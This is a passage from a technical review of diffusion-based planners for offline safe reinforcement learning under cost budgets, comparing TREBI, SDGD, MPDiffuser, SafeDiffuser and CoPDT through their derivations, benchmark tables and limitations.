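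5. Execute its first action, observe the cost, update the remaining budget and return to step 2.

Reward guidance always stays on, but the cost term is usually far larger once the predicted cost exceeds the limit. That term has the same weight whether a plan is 0.1 or 50 over budget. On Pendulum, a pole-balancing task, raising $n$ from low values improved both reward and safety, but both got worse at 10,000. The paper attributes this decline to guidance that is no longer smooth.

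Each plan covers only part of an episode, 32 steps in most of the experiments, while $z_t$ covers the rest of it. If the cost predictor counts only the planned segment, the vehicle can use up the budget too early. Suppose fast driving costs 6 per segment, the trip has ten segments and the budget is 20. Each of the first three segments fits within the remaining budget, but together they use 18 units, leaving 2 for the other seven. A predictor that counts cost to the end of the episode avoids this, but it has to estimate what happens after the plan ends. On Pendulum, longer plans gave higher reward and fewer violations.

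### The remaining budget

TREBI discounts future reward and cost, so an event $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now. The remaining budget is

$$z_t=\frac{\kappa-\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i}{\gamma^t},\qquad\text{or step by step,}\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Suppose the budget is 20, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the vehicle has incurred a discounted cost of 12 by step 100. The remaining budget is 8, and dividing it by $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.366, gives the planner a limit of about 21.9. Without discounting, the limit would be 8. The division is necessary because the first step of a new plan has full weight, but the same step has a weight of only 0.366 in the original budget.

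The remaining budget can therefore exceed the original one even after the vehicle has used most of it. This is correct for a limit on discounted cost, but an operator who wants at most 20 violations per trip would probably not expect it. Over 1,000 steps, a constant cost of 0.2 per step adds up to 20 with discounting and 200 without. DSRL scores undiscounted totals, so a planner that met its discounted limit exactly could still fail the benchmark by a wide margin. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the problem.

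Updating $z_t$ matters because the planner replans from scratch at every step and would not otherwise account for the cost already incurred. The planner can also plan less conservatively if the episode incurs less cost than predicted.

With $\gamma=1$, this is the same subtraction that CDT applies to its cost-to-go (CTG) token. CDT feeds the result to a network that has learned which actions accompanied each value in the data, so a negative value falls outside the training range. TREBI uses the result only as a threshold. If costs cannot be negative and the vehicle has overspent, any sensible cost prediction is above the threshold, and cost guidance stays on. Overspending therefore has a predictable effect in TREBI if the cost predictor is accurate. SaFormer's check on candidate actions similarly relies on its critic.

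### What the bounds cover

For a trajectory drawn from the ideal distribution, Lin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C(\tau)\le\kappa+\sum_{t=0}^{H}\frac{\gamma^t K_c}{\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}} .$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of times the state and action occur together in the data, $H$ is the episode length, and $K_c$ is a constant that reflects how noisy the recorded costs are. If every pair on the trajectory occurs 100 times, $K_c$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the extra term is about 10 over a long episode, so a budget of 20 guarantees a cost of at most 30. If every pair occurs only once, the extra term is about 100. Robot states are continuous and rarely repeat exactly, so the counts would usually be very low.

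This inequality limits the cost of the planned trajectory. In a deterministic environment, the executed trajectory matches an accurate plan. The proof also treats the resulting policy as certain to avoid unsafe trajectories under the recorded dynamics too, but the example with actions A and B contradicts that step. The bound also applies to the ideal distribution, not to the one a trained diffusion model produces with approximate guidance.

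The reward bound compares TREBI's ideal policy $\pi^*$ with any other policy $\pi$ whose trajectory distribution meets both conditions. With $R_m$ as the largest possible reward per step and $K_T$ as a constant for the noise in the dynamics,

$$J_R(\pi^*)\ge J_R(\pi)-\frac{4R_m}{1-\gamma}\left[\big(1-\gamma^{H+1}\big)\sqrt{\frac{H\epsilon}{2}}+\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{H}\frac{\gamma^tK_T}{\sqrt{N(s_t,a_t)}}\right].$$

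The square-root term containing $\epsilon$ is there because the chosen trajectories may depend on more favorable dynamics than the real ones, and it vanishes in a deterministic environment. The sum is the error from limited data. With 1,000 steps, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=3$, the square-root term alone allows a loss of about $15{,}500\,R_m$, although no two policies can differ by more than $200\,R_m$. So in a random environment, the bound can help identify which factors matter, but it doesn't guarantee a useful level of reward. The formula also divides by zero at $\gamma=1$, the value the paper uses in four of its seven simulated environments.

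### Simulation results in 2023

The experiments predate DSRL. Lin and colleagues collected or reused data from policies that ignored cost, and tested five budgets per dataset: 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of a maximum. For the running robots, the maximum was the average cost of Diffuser planning without a limit. For the other tasks, it was the average cost of the policy that collected the data. The 100 per cent budget therefore required little or no cost reduction on average.

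| Environment | Steps per episode | Steps planned | $\gamma$ | $n$ | Maximum budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 128 | 1 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 50 | 32 | 1 | 1,000 | 14 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | 1,000 | 32 | 0.99 | 100 | 130 to 731 |
| Car-Circle | 500 | 32 | 1 | 100 | 150 |
| Ball-Reach | 250 | 32 | 1 | 100 | 35 |

For the three running robots, the cost is speed, which also makes up much of the reward, so these tests mainly show whether the budget can slow a robot down. The paper reports almost no violations, even in single episodes, at budgets of 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the maximum. At 20 and 40 per cent, no method kept even its average cost within the budget on some datasets. TREBI did better at these tight budgets when the recordings included more slow running, as expected from the condition on the share of safe trajectories.

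The comparison included two methods that also train once for all budgets. BCORLE(λ) adds the cost multiplier to the state and searches for a suitable multiplier for each budget, while BCQ-Sauté adds the remaining budget to the state and penalizes overspending. The authors retrained the other two methods, BCQ-Lag and CPQ, for every budget. TREBI had fewer violations overall than these four methods and earned competitive reward. The authors also tested TREBI on 100 random budgets between zero and the maximum and report that it performed consistently well, so its results did not depend on the five chosen budgets.

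### Ten days of live advertising

The paper also tested TREBI on a live advertising platform. Each advertiser sets a maximum payment for the day and a target ratio of sales to that payment. A standard bid is calculated from predicted clicks, purchases and sales, and for each advertising slot the policy chooses a multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5 for that bid. Reward is what the advertiser pays, and cost is the negative of the resulting sales value. An advertiser with a maximum payment of 200 and a target ratio of 5 needs more than 1,000 in sales, so the budget is −1,000. Cost starts each day at zero, which is above the budget, so the constraint is violated until the policy generates enough sales.

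Lin and colleagues trained on about 1.9 billion bidding records, collected over a month from 42,376 advertisers. They then ran the policies for ten days and evaluated about 486 million records from 29,660 advertisers. Each advertiser switched between the methods so that differences between advertisers would not favor any one method.

| Method | Trajectories that missed the sales target | Total payments compared with BCQ-Lag |
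|---|---|---|
| TREBI | 14.69% | +7.15% |
| BCORLE(λ) | 18.66% | +1.55% |
| CPQ | 20.75% | −0.76% |
| BCQ-Sauté | 21.49% | −2.55% |
| BCQ-Lag | 22.94% | 0.00% |

A trajectory here is one advertiser's day. TREBI missed the target on about one day in seven, although its derivation aims for no misses. Other bidders and shoppers make this environment random, so a safe plan doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. Still, TREBI had both the highest payments and the fewest misses. The fairest comparison is with BCORLE(λ), which also adapts to each budget and had produced the training data for 60 per cent of advertisers. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were at a disadvantage because they were trained for a single average budget, while the actual budgets ranged from 20 to about 2,000. The paper gives no error bars for these figures.

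The test also reports something that DSRL's averages leave out, namely how often individual trajectories break the limit.

### Later tests at tighter budgets

TREBI did much worse when other groups ran it on DSRL. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 26 tasks, with a budget of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere. TREBI met the budget on five of them. Its normalized cost averaged 1.36 on SafetyGymnasium, 2.45 on BulletSafetyGym and 3.18 on the driving tasks.

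In 2026, Chen and colleagues published results for all 38 tasks at a budget of 10. They report that TREBI was safe on 15 tasks, although the listed values show 14. Its average normalized cost was 1.94. In the same table, CDT had a higher average cost but also earned more reward, 0.41 against TREBI's 0.28.

| Task family | Tasks | TREBI within budget | Average normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, navigation | 16 | 5 | 1.93 |
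| SafetyGymnasium, velocity | 5 | 3 | 1.93 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 0 | 3.15 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 6 | 0.81 |

TREBI met the budget on six driving tasks, but its normalized reward on each was 0.10 or less, so the car probably stayed safe by making little progress.

The later table repeats all nine of Zheng and colleagues' SafetyGymnasium results for TREBI unchanged, so the two tables are not independent. Results differ on the other 17 shared tasks, but they don't change consistently with the budget. When the budget doubles from 5 to 10, the average realized cost rises from about 12 to 31 on BulletSafetyGym but falls from about 16 to 8 on the driving tasks. Differences in training or settings between the two groups must have mattered at least as much as the budget.

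These budgets were also tighter than most of Lin and colleagues' original ones. For a circling car, the lowest of their five fixed budgets was 30, and only their random budgets went lower. Both later groups used TREBI as a baseline for their own methods.

TREBI is also slow. Chen and colleagues measured 1.1 decisions per second on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, so an episode of 1,000 steps takes about 15 minutes. A car traveling at 50 km/h would cover almost 13 meters between decisions. Lin and colleagues had tested one remedy on HalfCheetah, executing four actions from each plan before planning again. Reward fell slightly and violations were insignificant for most budgets, but a car controlled this way would not react to anything new until it had finished the four actions.

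### Predicting cost from noise

Chen and colleagues trace TREBI's violations to its cost predictor. On several DSRL tasks, they found a low and unstable correlation between the predicted and true total cost of noisy trajectories. TREBI uses this prediction at every denoising step to decide whether to apply cost guidance, so a bad estimate can switch guidance on or off at the wrong time.

Some of this error is unavoidable. At the start of denoising, a plan is almost pure noise, so a predictor trained with squared error can do little better than output the average cost in the data. If that average is 35 and the remaining budget is 20, cost guidance turns on for every plan, including those that would have ended up low-cost. If the average is 12, guidance stays off until the plan has taken shape. By then the planner makes only small adjustments, because the shift shrinks with the noise.

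TREBI, like the older multiplier methods, needs the predictor to get the absolute level of cost right, so a high correlation would not be enough either. Choosing among finished plans helps somewhat, because those plans contain no noise, but the choice relies on the same predictor and is limited to the plans that the guidance has produced.

The survey *Diffusion Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) recommends several precautions for guidance of this kind: telling the predictor the current noise level, training it on noisy samples, or adjusting the guidance weight during denoising. It adds that guidance only steers the planner and does not guarantee that the result satisfies a constraint. *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning* (2026) instead computes the cost gradient on the model's current estimate of the clean trajectory, in experiments with a simulated seven-joint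 robot arm. In the notation used earlier, that estimate is

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_k-\sigma_k\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}} .$$

The cost predictor then receives something closer to a real trajectory. Early in denoising, however, $\hat x_0$ is roughly an average of all the trajectories the plan could still become. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average runs through the obstacle, so its predicted cost is high even though all of the possible trajectories are safe. Chen and colleagues' own planner conditions the diffusion model on the budget, so it doesn't need a cost predictor.

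## Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion: the budget as a condition, reward as a gradient

Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), a planner by Chen and colleagues, targets the same distribution of trajectories as TREBI but samples from it differently. TREBI uses gradients both to raise reward and to lower cost, while SDGD gives the requested budget to the diffusion model as an input and uses gradients only to raise reward.

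### Turning the limit into a condition

With $p_\beta$ again for the distribution of recorded trajectories and $\kappa$ for the budget, the target is

$$q^*(\tau)\propto p_\beta(\tau)\;\mathbb I[C(\tau)\le\kappa]\;e^{\alpha R(\tau)} .$$

The indicator $\mathbb I$ is 1 for trajectories within the budget and 0 for all others.

A guided planner follows the gradient of the logarithm of such a formula. For the exponential, the logarithm is $\alpha R(\tau)$, which has a usable gradient. For the indicator, the logarithm is zero within the budget and minus infinity above it. If the budget is 10, plans that cost 11 and 30 both have a logarithm of minus infinity, so there is no gradient to show which change would lower their cost. TREBI's steep penalty does provide a gradient, but it needs a well-chosen weight and a cost predictor that works on noisy plans.

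SDGD doesn't differentiate the indicator at all. Once normalized, the first two factors are simply the distribution of recorded trajectories that meet the limit, $p_\beta(\tau\mid C\le\kappa)$. The gradient then splits into two parts:

$$\nabla\log q^*(\tau)=\nabla\log p_\beta(\tau\mid C\le\kappa)+\alpha\,\nabla R(\tau).$$

A conditional diffusion model can learn the first part directly from examples, and a reward predictor supplies the second. In outline, each denoising step uses the noise estimate

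$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\kappa,k)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)-\lambda\,\sigma_k\nabla R_\phi(x_k).$$

The first two terms are classifier-free guidance on the budget, with strength $w$, and the last is classifier guidance on reward, with strength $\lambda$. The split is exact for clean trajectories but approximate for noisy ones, where the reward predictor outputs an average reward over the plans that the noisy trajectory could denoise into.

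As with B2R's shared model, the training data must pair a trajectory with a total cost of 8, for example, with budgets of 10, 20 and 30. Otherwise, the network will learn to match the budget instead of staying under it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) proposed the same division of roles a year earlier in *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*. Their planner, TCDP, also targets $p_\beta(\tau\mid C\le\kappa)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)}$. They contrast it with CDT, whose objective they write as a cost of exactly $\kappa$ and the highest return available at that cost. A CDT user has to find that return for every budget, whereas TCDP uses one reward setting for all of them. TCDP relabels and augments the recorded costs so that the condition covers many limits. The three-page paper describes its benchmark results in words and gives no figures, so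 the evidence for this design comes almost entirely from SDGD.

### How a reward gradient can raise cost

In the exact distribution, favoring reward can never produce a trajectory that exceeds the budget. In the five-trajectory example from the discussion of TREBI, weighting the three safe trajectories by return raises their average cost from 7 to about 8.3, but trajectories above the budget of 10 still have zero probability.

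The sampler has no such stop. In most of these datasets the trajectories with the highest returns also have high costs, so a reward predictor learns that driving faster is better, and its gradient pushes plans in that direction whatever the budget. If a small step of size $\eta$ moves a plan along the reward gradient, its cost changes by roughly

$$\eta\,\nabla C\cdot\nabla R .$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, this is positive and the cost rises. The budget condition pushes the cost down, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

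Chen and colleagues varied both strengths on the MetaDrive driving simulator. Each entry gives normalized reward, then normalized cost. The rows show reward guidance at its lowest setting and at multiples of that setting.

| Reward guidance | Budget guidance $w=1$ | $w=2$ | $w=4$ | $w=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.40 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.41 / 0.11 |
| ×2 | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.16 |
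| ×4 | 0.49 / 0.78 | 0.44 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.18 |
| ×8 | 0.51 / 1.84 | 0.46 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.21 |

With the weakest budget guidance, increasing the reward guidance eightfold adds 0.12 to the reward and multiplies the cost by 13. With the strongest budget guidance, the same increase hardly changes the cost but lowers the reward. Only one of the 16 combinations exceeds the limit, which is reassuring for anyone who must choose the guidance strengths without trial runs. Still, for the same budget, the cost ranges from 11 to 184 per cent of the limit depending on these two strengths, which the user of the policy never sees.

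### Feasible Trajectory Relabelling

To weaken the pull toward costly plans, SDGD changes the reward predictor's training labels. A plan covers $L$ steps, but the vehicle executes only the beginning before planning again. Feasible Trajectory Relabelling (FTR) therefore adds a large negative number $r_{\text{us}}$ to the return of any recorded segment that incurs cost in its first $f$ steps. Other segments keep their true return.

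The penalty has to be large enough that no segment with an early cost can outrank one without. Chen and colleagues derive the condition from the lowest and highest rewards per step in the data:

$$r_{\text{us}}<\frac{(r_{\min}-r_{\max})(1-\gamma^L)}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and 32 planned steps, the right side is −27.5. Suppose the penalty is −28. A fast segment with a return of 20 and a collision at step 3 gets a label of −8, while a slow segment without a collision and with a return of 12 keeps a label of 12, so the predictor's gradient will point toward the slow segment.

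Chen and colleagues stress that this adds no cost classifier, but the reward predictor in effect does part of that job. A network that learns these labels by squared error from noisy plans should output the expected return minus 28 times the probability of an early cost. A change to the plan that raises this probability by ten percentage points would then have to raise the expected return by at least 2.8 to avoid lowering the network's output. Estimating that probability from noisy plans is the kind of task on which they fault TREBI's cost predictor. This version is probably easier, because it covers only a few steps and requires predicting whether any cost occurs, not how much. Errors also do less damage here, since the budget condition still limits cost.

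The relabelling doesn't depend on the size of the budget. An early collision gets the same penalty whether the user has allowed 10 units of cost or 80, so the reward gradient steers the planner away from costs that a loose budget would permit. In the ablation, larger values of $f$ made the planner more conservative. Without relabelling, stronger reward guidance earned more reward but exceeded the cost limit.

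The paper supports FTR with a proposition about three versions of the same denoising run: one guided by the budget alone, one that adds the ordinary reward gradient, and one that adds the gradient from the relabelled returns. Write $\tau^R$ and $\tau^{\hat R}$ for the finished plans of the last two. The proposition states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C(\tau^{\hat R})\le C(\tau^{R})-\eta\,|r_{\text{us}}|\,\Gamma_f+\bar\epsilon .$$

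The proposition assumes that, with probability $1-\delta$, alignment is at least $\Gamma_f>0$. Alignment here means how strongly the direction that makes an early cost more likely also raises the plan's total cost. The term $\bar\epsilon$ bounds the error of the first-order approximation.

The relabelled gradient is the ordinary one minus $|r_{\text{us}}|$ times the gradient of the early-cost probability. A single step along it therefore changes the cost by the ordinary amount minus $|r_{\text{us}}|$ times the alignment, which gives the formula. The conclusion thus follows almost directly from the assumption. The assumption is plausible, since avoiding a collision now usually lowers the total cost, but it can fail. A car that holds its speed to stay clear of a vehicle behind it may incur no cost at first and then leave the road at the next bend.

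The result also only describes cost relative to ordinary reward guidance. If ordinary reward guidance gives a plan that costs 20 and relabelling removes 5, the plan still costs 15, which exceeds a budget of 10. A larger penalty also means larger steps, for which a first-order approximation is less accurate, even though the bound seems to improve without limit as the penalty grows.

### Results on 38 tasks at a budget of 10

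In Chen and colleagues' test on all 38 DSRL tasks, SDGD met the budget on 36 and CDT on 16. SDGD's average normalized cost was 0.70 and its average normalized reward was 0.33. Chen and colleagues count 21 tasks on which SDGD earned the highest reward of any safe method, but the paper's printed values give 20, including two ties.

| Task family | Tasks | Within budget | Average reward | Average cost |
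|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, navigation | 16 | 15 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| SafetyGymnasium, velocity | 5 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 7 | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The navigation results are the most impressive, because CDT stayed within this budget on only 3 of those tasks. But SDGD often stays safe there by achieving very little. On the four button tasks its reward is between −0.05 and 0.05, and one of these, at 0.02, counts as a win because the only other safe method scored −0.04. Eight of the 36 safe results have a reward below 0.1. On some tasks, a higher reward may not be possible within such a tight budget, but the table doesn't show whether this is the case.

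SDGD's two failures were Drone-Circle, where its normalized cost was 4.56, and the easier point-circle task, where it was 2.74. Both tasks had safe solutions, since CDT earned a reward of 0.53 on the point-circle task at a cost of 0.42, and FISOR, Zheng and colleagues' method, earned 0.49 on Drone-Circle at a cost of 0.09. SDGD broke the cost limit on Drone-Circle and still earned a reward of only −0.09.

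SDGD earned a reward of 0.09 on Walker2d, while CAPS, a value-based method that switches between policies, earned 0.80. Caution can't explain SDGD's low reward, because its cost was 0.98 of the budget and CAPS's was 0.01. The planner probably failed to make the robot walk properly.

SDGD also has a normalized cost of 0.98 on the harder car-goal task and Ant-Circle. A realized cost of 9.8 against a limit of 10, averaged over 60 episodes, could easily exceed the limit in another test. Without all three tasks, SDGD would still have 33 safe results, more than any other method in the table.

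### Other budgets, and a budget that changes on the way

Testing at a single budget reveals little about whether a policy responds to its budget input, so Chen and colleagues also ran SDGD without retraining at limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks. Normalized cost stayed below 1 at every limit, and reward rose as the limit loosened. The baselines mostly exceeded the tight limits or remained too cautious at the loose ones. This is the right kind of test, but its narrow range leaves out the standard protocol's limits of 40 and 80, where FTR's fixed penalty would be most likely to restrict the policy.

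In another test, the limit rose during an episode from 1 to 3 and then to 10. SDGD kept its cost below the current limit and earned more reward after each increase. Because the limit only rose, a policy that was safe before a change was certain to remain safe just after it. A falling limit is harder to meet and can be impossible, for example if a vehicle has already incurred 8 units of cost when the operator lowers the total limit from 10 to 3.

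In two ablations, SDGD earned less reward without the reward gradient and exceeded the cost limit without the budget condition. Chen and colleagues then swapped the roles, conditioning the model on reward and using a gradient to lower cost. Each entry again gives reward and cost.

| Task | SDGD | Roles swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.97 / 0.03 | 2.18 / 3.84 |
| Drone-Run | 0.35 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 9.38 |
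| Hopper-Velocity | 0.63 / 0.34 | 0.18 / 1.92 |
| CarButton1 | −0.04 / 0.63 | 0.06 / 2.01 |
| CarButton2 | −0.05 / 0.62 | 0.02 / 1.11 |

The swapped version exceeded the limit on all five tasks. On Car-Run, its reward was more than twice the best in the data, so its plans had taken the car well outside the recorded behavior. This is good evidence that a gradient is a poor way to enforce a limit, and it fits TREBI's results at tight budgets. However, SDGD had succeeded on all five tasks, and it would have been interesting to also test Drone-Circle, where conditioning on the budget failed badly.

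SDGD makes 2.1 decisions per second, about twice as many as TREBI on the same graphics card. A car traveling at 50 km/h would still cover 6.6 meters between SDGD's decisions.

### MPDiffuser: checking that a plan can happen

SDGD limits the cost of plans, but the budget applies to what the vehicle does. A planner that generates states and actions together can produce states that the actions would not lead to. The planned states may pass around an obstacle while the actions, once executed, drive the vehicle into it. A cost estimate for such a plan does not measure the cost of executing it.

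Balim, Li and Du (2026), in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making*, address this with a second diffusion model. Their system, MPDiffuser, first appeared in December 2025, before SDGD. It has a planner, which denoises states and actions together, and a dynamics model, which denoises only the states, given the actions. At each noise level the dynamics model first corrects the states so that they follow from the current actions, and then the planner pulls the whole trajectory back toward the task. After sampling several finished plans, the system selects one:

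1. Two small networks predict each plan's reward and cost.
2. The system discards plans whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget.
3. It executes the first action of the remaining plan with the highest predicted reward. If no plan remains, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

These cost predictions come from noise-free plans, which avoids TREBI's main difficulty. But like TREBI's plans, they cover only part of an episode (32 or 64 steps), so a plan that uses the whole remaining budget within those steps would pass the check. The filter therefore has little effect until the budget is nearly gone, and spreading the cost over the episode must depend mostly on the target return and cost given to the planner. Balim and colleagues scale these targets with parameters tuned separately for each task. Changing the parameters can make one trained model more or less cautious, but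 an operator who has only recordings would need another way to choose them.

MPDiffuser was tested on seven DSRL tasks with 16 sampled plans per decision. Its results are averaged over budgets of 20, 40 and 80, with 60 trials at each budget. The SDGD results shown alongside are for a budget of 10.

| Task | MPDiffuser, budgets 20 to 80 | SDGD, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.81 / 0.37 | 0.63 / 0.34 |
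| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.80 / 0.27 | 0.09 / 0.98 |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.00 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.74 / 0.88 | 0.43 / 0.86 |
| PointCircle1 | 0.58 / 0.94 | 0.31 / 2.74 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.63 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.76 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.14 / 0.84 |

MPDiffuser's average normalized cost stayed below 1 on all seven tasks, while CDT exceeded that limit on three of them in the same test. MPDiffuser also got more reward than SDGD on every task, but its budgets were two to eight times as large, so the columns can't be used to rank the two methods. As with RCDT, the average rules out exceeding the limit at any budget only if it is at most one third, and only Walker2d's 0.27 is that low. Nobody has published a test of both planners at the same budget.

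A separate experiment shows more clearly what the dynamics model contributes. The task was to balance a pendulum upright without exceeding a fixed angular velocity. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for different numbers of sampled plans.

| Sampled plans | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 62 | 89 | 91 | 88 | 74 | 66 |
| MPDiffuser | 69 | 84 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 91 |

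Choosing among a few plans helps both versions. With 64 plans, the planner alone loses nearly all of that gain, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an impossible plan that looks excellent, and the selection step picks it. TREBI also picks the best-looking of several finished plans, so it may have the same weakness.

In a simulation of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, the budget was 10 and cost measured how often the body tilted. Over 1,250 trials, MPDiffuser had a normalized cost of 0.91, compared with 1.05 for the planner alone and 1.54 for Diffuser. Balim and colleagues also ran MPDiffuser on the real robot, which incurred no cost and walked at 0.55 meters per second when the command was 0.5. But the onboard computer could sample only one plan per decision, so the budget filter had no alternatives to select from. The comparison policy, which had no budget, also incurred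 no cost.

The full version of MPDiffuser takes 0.58 seconds per action on an RTX 4090. Starting each plan from the previous one cut this to 0.058 seconds on a hopping task without a cost limit, with some loss of reward. The same shortcut might speed up SDGD, which also replans as it goes.

### Bounds on every state are a different problem

Some diffusion planners described as "safe" or "constrained" do not budget cost at all. They require each planned state to satisfy a condition such as staying outside an obstacle:

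$$b(s_t)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \sum_t c_t\le\kappa .$$

If each violation costs 1, the condition on the left is equivalent to a budget of zero, so the car must never leave the road. Under a budget of 10, the car may leave the road for up to ten steps, and the planner has to choose when doing so is worthwhile. That choice links all the steps of an episode, whereas a per-state condition applies to each step separately. Moving the boundary outward by a meter would not reproduce the budget, because the car could then drive beyond the original line at every step.

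*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enforces such conditions during denoising. At every noise level, it solves a quadratic program to find the smallest change to the planner's update that moves each state toward the safe region fast enough, or keeps it there. With enough denoising steps, the finished plan satisfies the condition almost surely. The designer must write the condition as a differentiable function of the state, which is easy for a low ceiling over a walking robot but harder for DSRL's driving cost, which combines several kinds of violation into one total.

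The guarantee covers the plan, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between planning and control. Moving planned states into the safe region doesn't help if no action leads to those states. In the pendulum experiment, SafeDiffuser succeeded in 42 to 62 per cent of trials, a lower rate than even the planner alone at every number of samples.

Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues measured this gap in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025). They compared three ways to constrain a trained planner without retraining it: projecting each noisy plan onto the allowed set, adjusting a multiplier during denoising, and combining that multiplier with a quadratic penalty (the augmented Lagrangian method). In two locomotion tasks with a bound on the speed of one joint, they recorded the total violation in the plan and after execution.

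| Sampler | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, unconstrained | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| Projection | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Multiplier | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Projection produced perfect plans on both tasks, but the robot still committed violations on both when it executed them. On Swimmer, the two methods with slightly imperfect plans were much safer in execution. They were also over 300 times faster per denoising step than projection, because they don't solve an optimization problem at each step.

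Constrained Diffusers could in principle handle a budget, because its general formulation limits the expected value of a function of the whole trajectory, and that function could be total cost minus $\kappa$. The sampler adjusts the multiplier during sampling, so a new budget would not require a new model, unlike in older methods that fix the multiplier during training. But the sampler would need the gradient of total cost at every noise level, and therefore a cost predictor for noisy plans, as in TREBI. The experiments cover only obstacles, joint speeds and a moving ball to avoid.

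## Several constraints and new tasks: CoPDT and CORMA

The systems so far take a single budget number, and their training data determine which costs it counts. MetaDrive has only one cost total, so an operator with a budget of 20 cannot set separate limits of 2 collisions and 18 steps of speeding. The number also doesn't specify the rule that defines a cost. If a fleet drives in two cities with different speed limits, staying within 20 steps of speeding requires different driving in each, but the network receives the same CTG of 20 in both.

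Papers on this problem often claim generalization to new "constraints", a word that can refer to three separate abilities:

| Claim | Example | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| New budget | A policy trained with collision budgets of 10, 20 and 40 gets a budget of 27 | One number |
| New combination | A policy trained with 10 for collisions and 40 for speeding, and with 40 and 10, gets 10 for both | One number per constraint |
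| New constraint | A policy trained on limits of 50 and 70 km/h has to keep to 60, or to stay out of bus lanes | Some description or example of the rule |

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a network may interpolate well between cost budgets of 20 and 40 but have no input that lets a user specify a constraint about bus lanes.

### CoPDT: identifying the constraint from an example

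In *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer* (NeurIPS 2025), Xue, Zhang and colleagues train one transformer on recordings from many tasks. The user gives their system, CoPDT, a budget and one expert trajectory from the task, with a cost of 0 or 1 marked at every step. CoPDT infers the current rule from this trajectory.

An older method, Prompt-DT, places a short excerpt of such a trajectory before the model's input. That works poorly for costs because violations are rare. If 2 per cent of steps incur a cost and they are scattered at random, about 82 per cent of ten-step excerpts contain no violation at all. CoPDT therefore encodes the whole trajectory, and uses separate networks for safe and unsafe steps:

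$$z=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb I[c_t=0]\,p_s(s_t,a_t,r_t)+\mathbb I[c_t=1]\,p_u(s_t,a_t,r_t)\Big).$$

The cost label selects the network, so it affects the result more directly than it would as one input among many. Three further networks are trained to predict the next state, the reward and the cost from a state, an action and the encoding $z$. Suppose one task penalizes speeds above 1.0 and another only speeds above 2.0. At a speed of 1.5, the correct cost is 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, so the cost predictor can be right in both only if $z$ distinguishes them.

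An example without violations is less informative because it shows only that the speeds it contains are allowed, and the limit could be anywhere above them. The encoder can then identify the limit only if the expert's driving resembles the driving in one of the training tasks.

### Choosing the return request automatically

CDT users also have to choose a return request, which can conflict with the budget. Xue and colleagues tested this on the easier point-button task with four return requests and four budgets. CDT's realized cost changed considerably with the requested return but hardly at all with the budget.

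CoPDT generates the return request itself. A network fits a normal distribution to the returns that recordings went on to earn, given the current state and the remaining budget. At every step the system draws a number of values from this distribution and takes the $\beta_t$-quantile as the RTG. The paper describes a quantile that falls as the vehicle uses up its budget, which its formula, rearranged, expresses as

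$$\beta_t=\beta_{\text{end}}+(\beta_{\text{start}}-\beta_{\text{end}})\,\frac{\hat C_t}{\hat C_1}.$$

With $\beta_{\text{start}}=0.99$, $\beta_{\text{end}}=0.5$ and half the budget left, the system takes roughly the 75th percentile. (As printed, the formula also takes the minimum of this value and $\beta_{\text{end}}$, which would keep the quantile at $\beta_{\text{end}}$ until the budget ran out. A maximum was probably intended.) Because the system generates a new RTG at each step, an unexpected cost lowers the return request as well as the CTG, whereas in CDT the cost does not change the return request.

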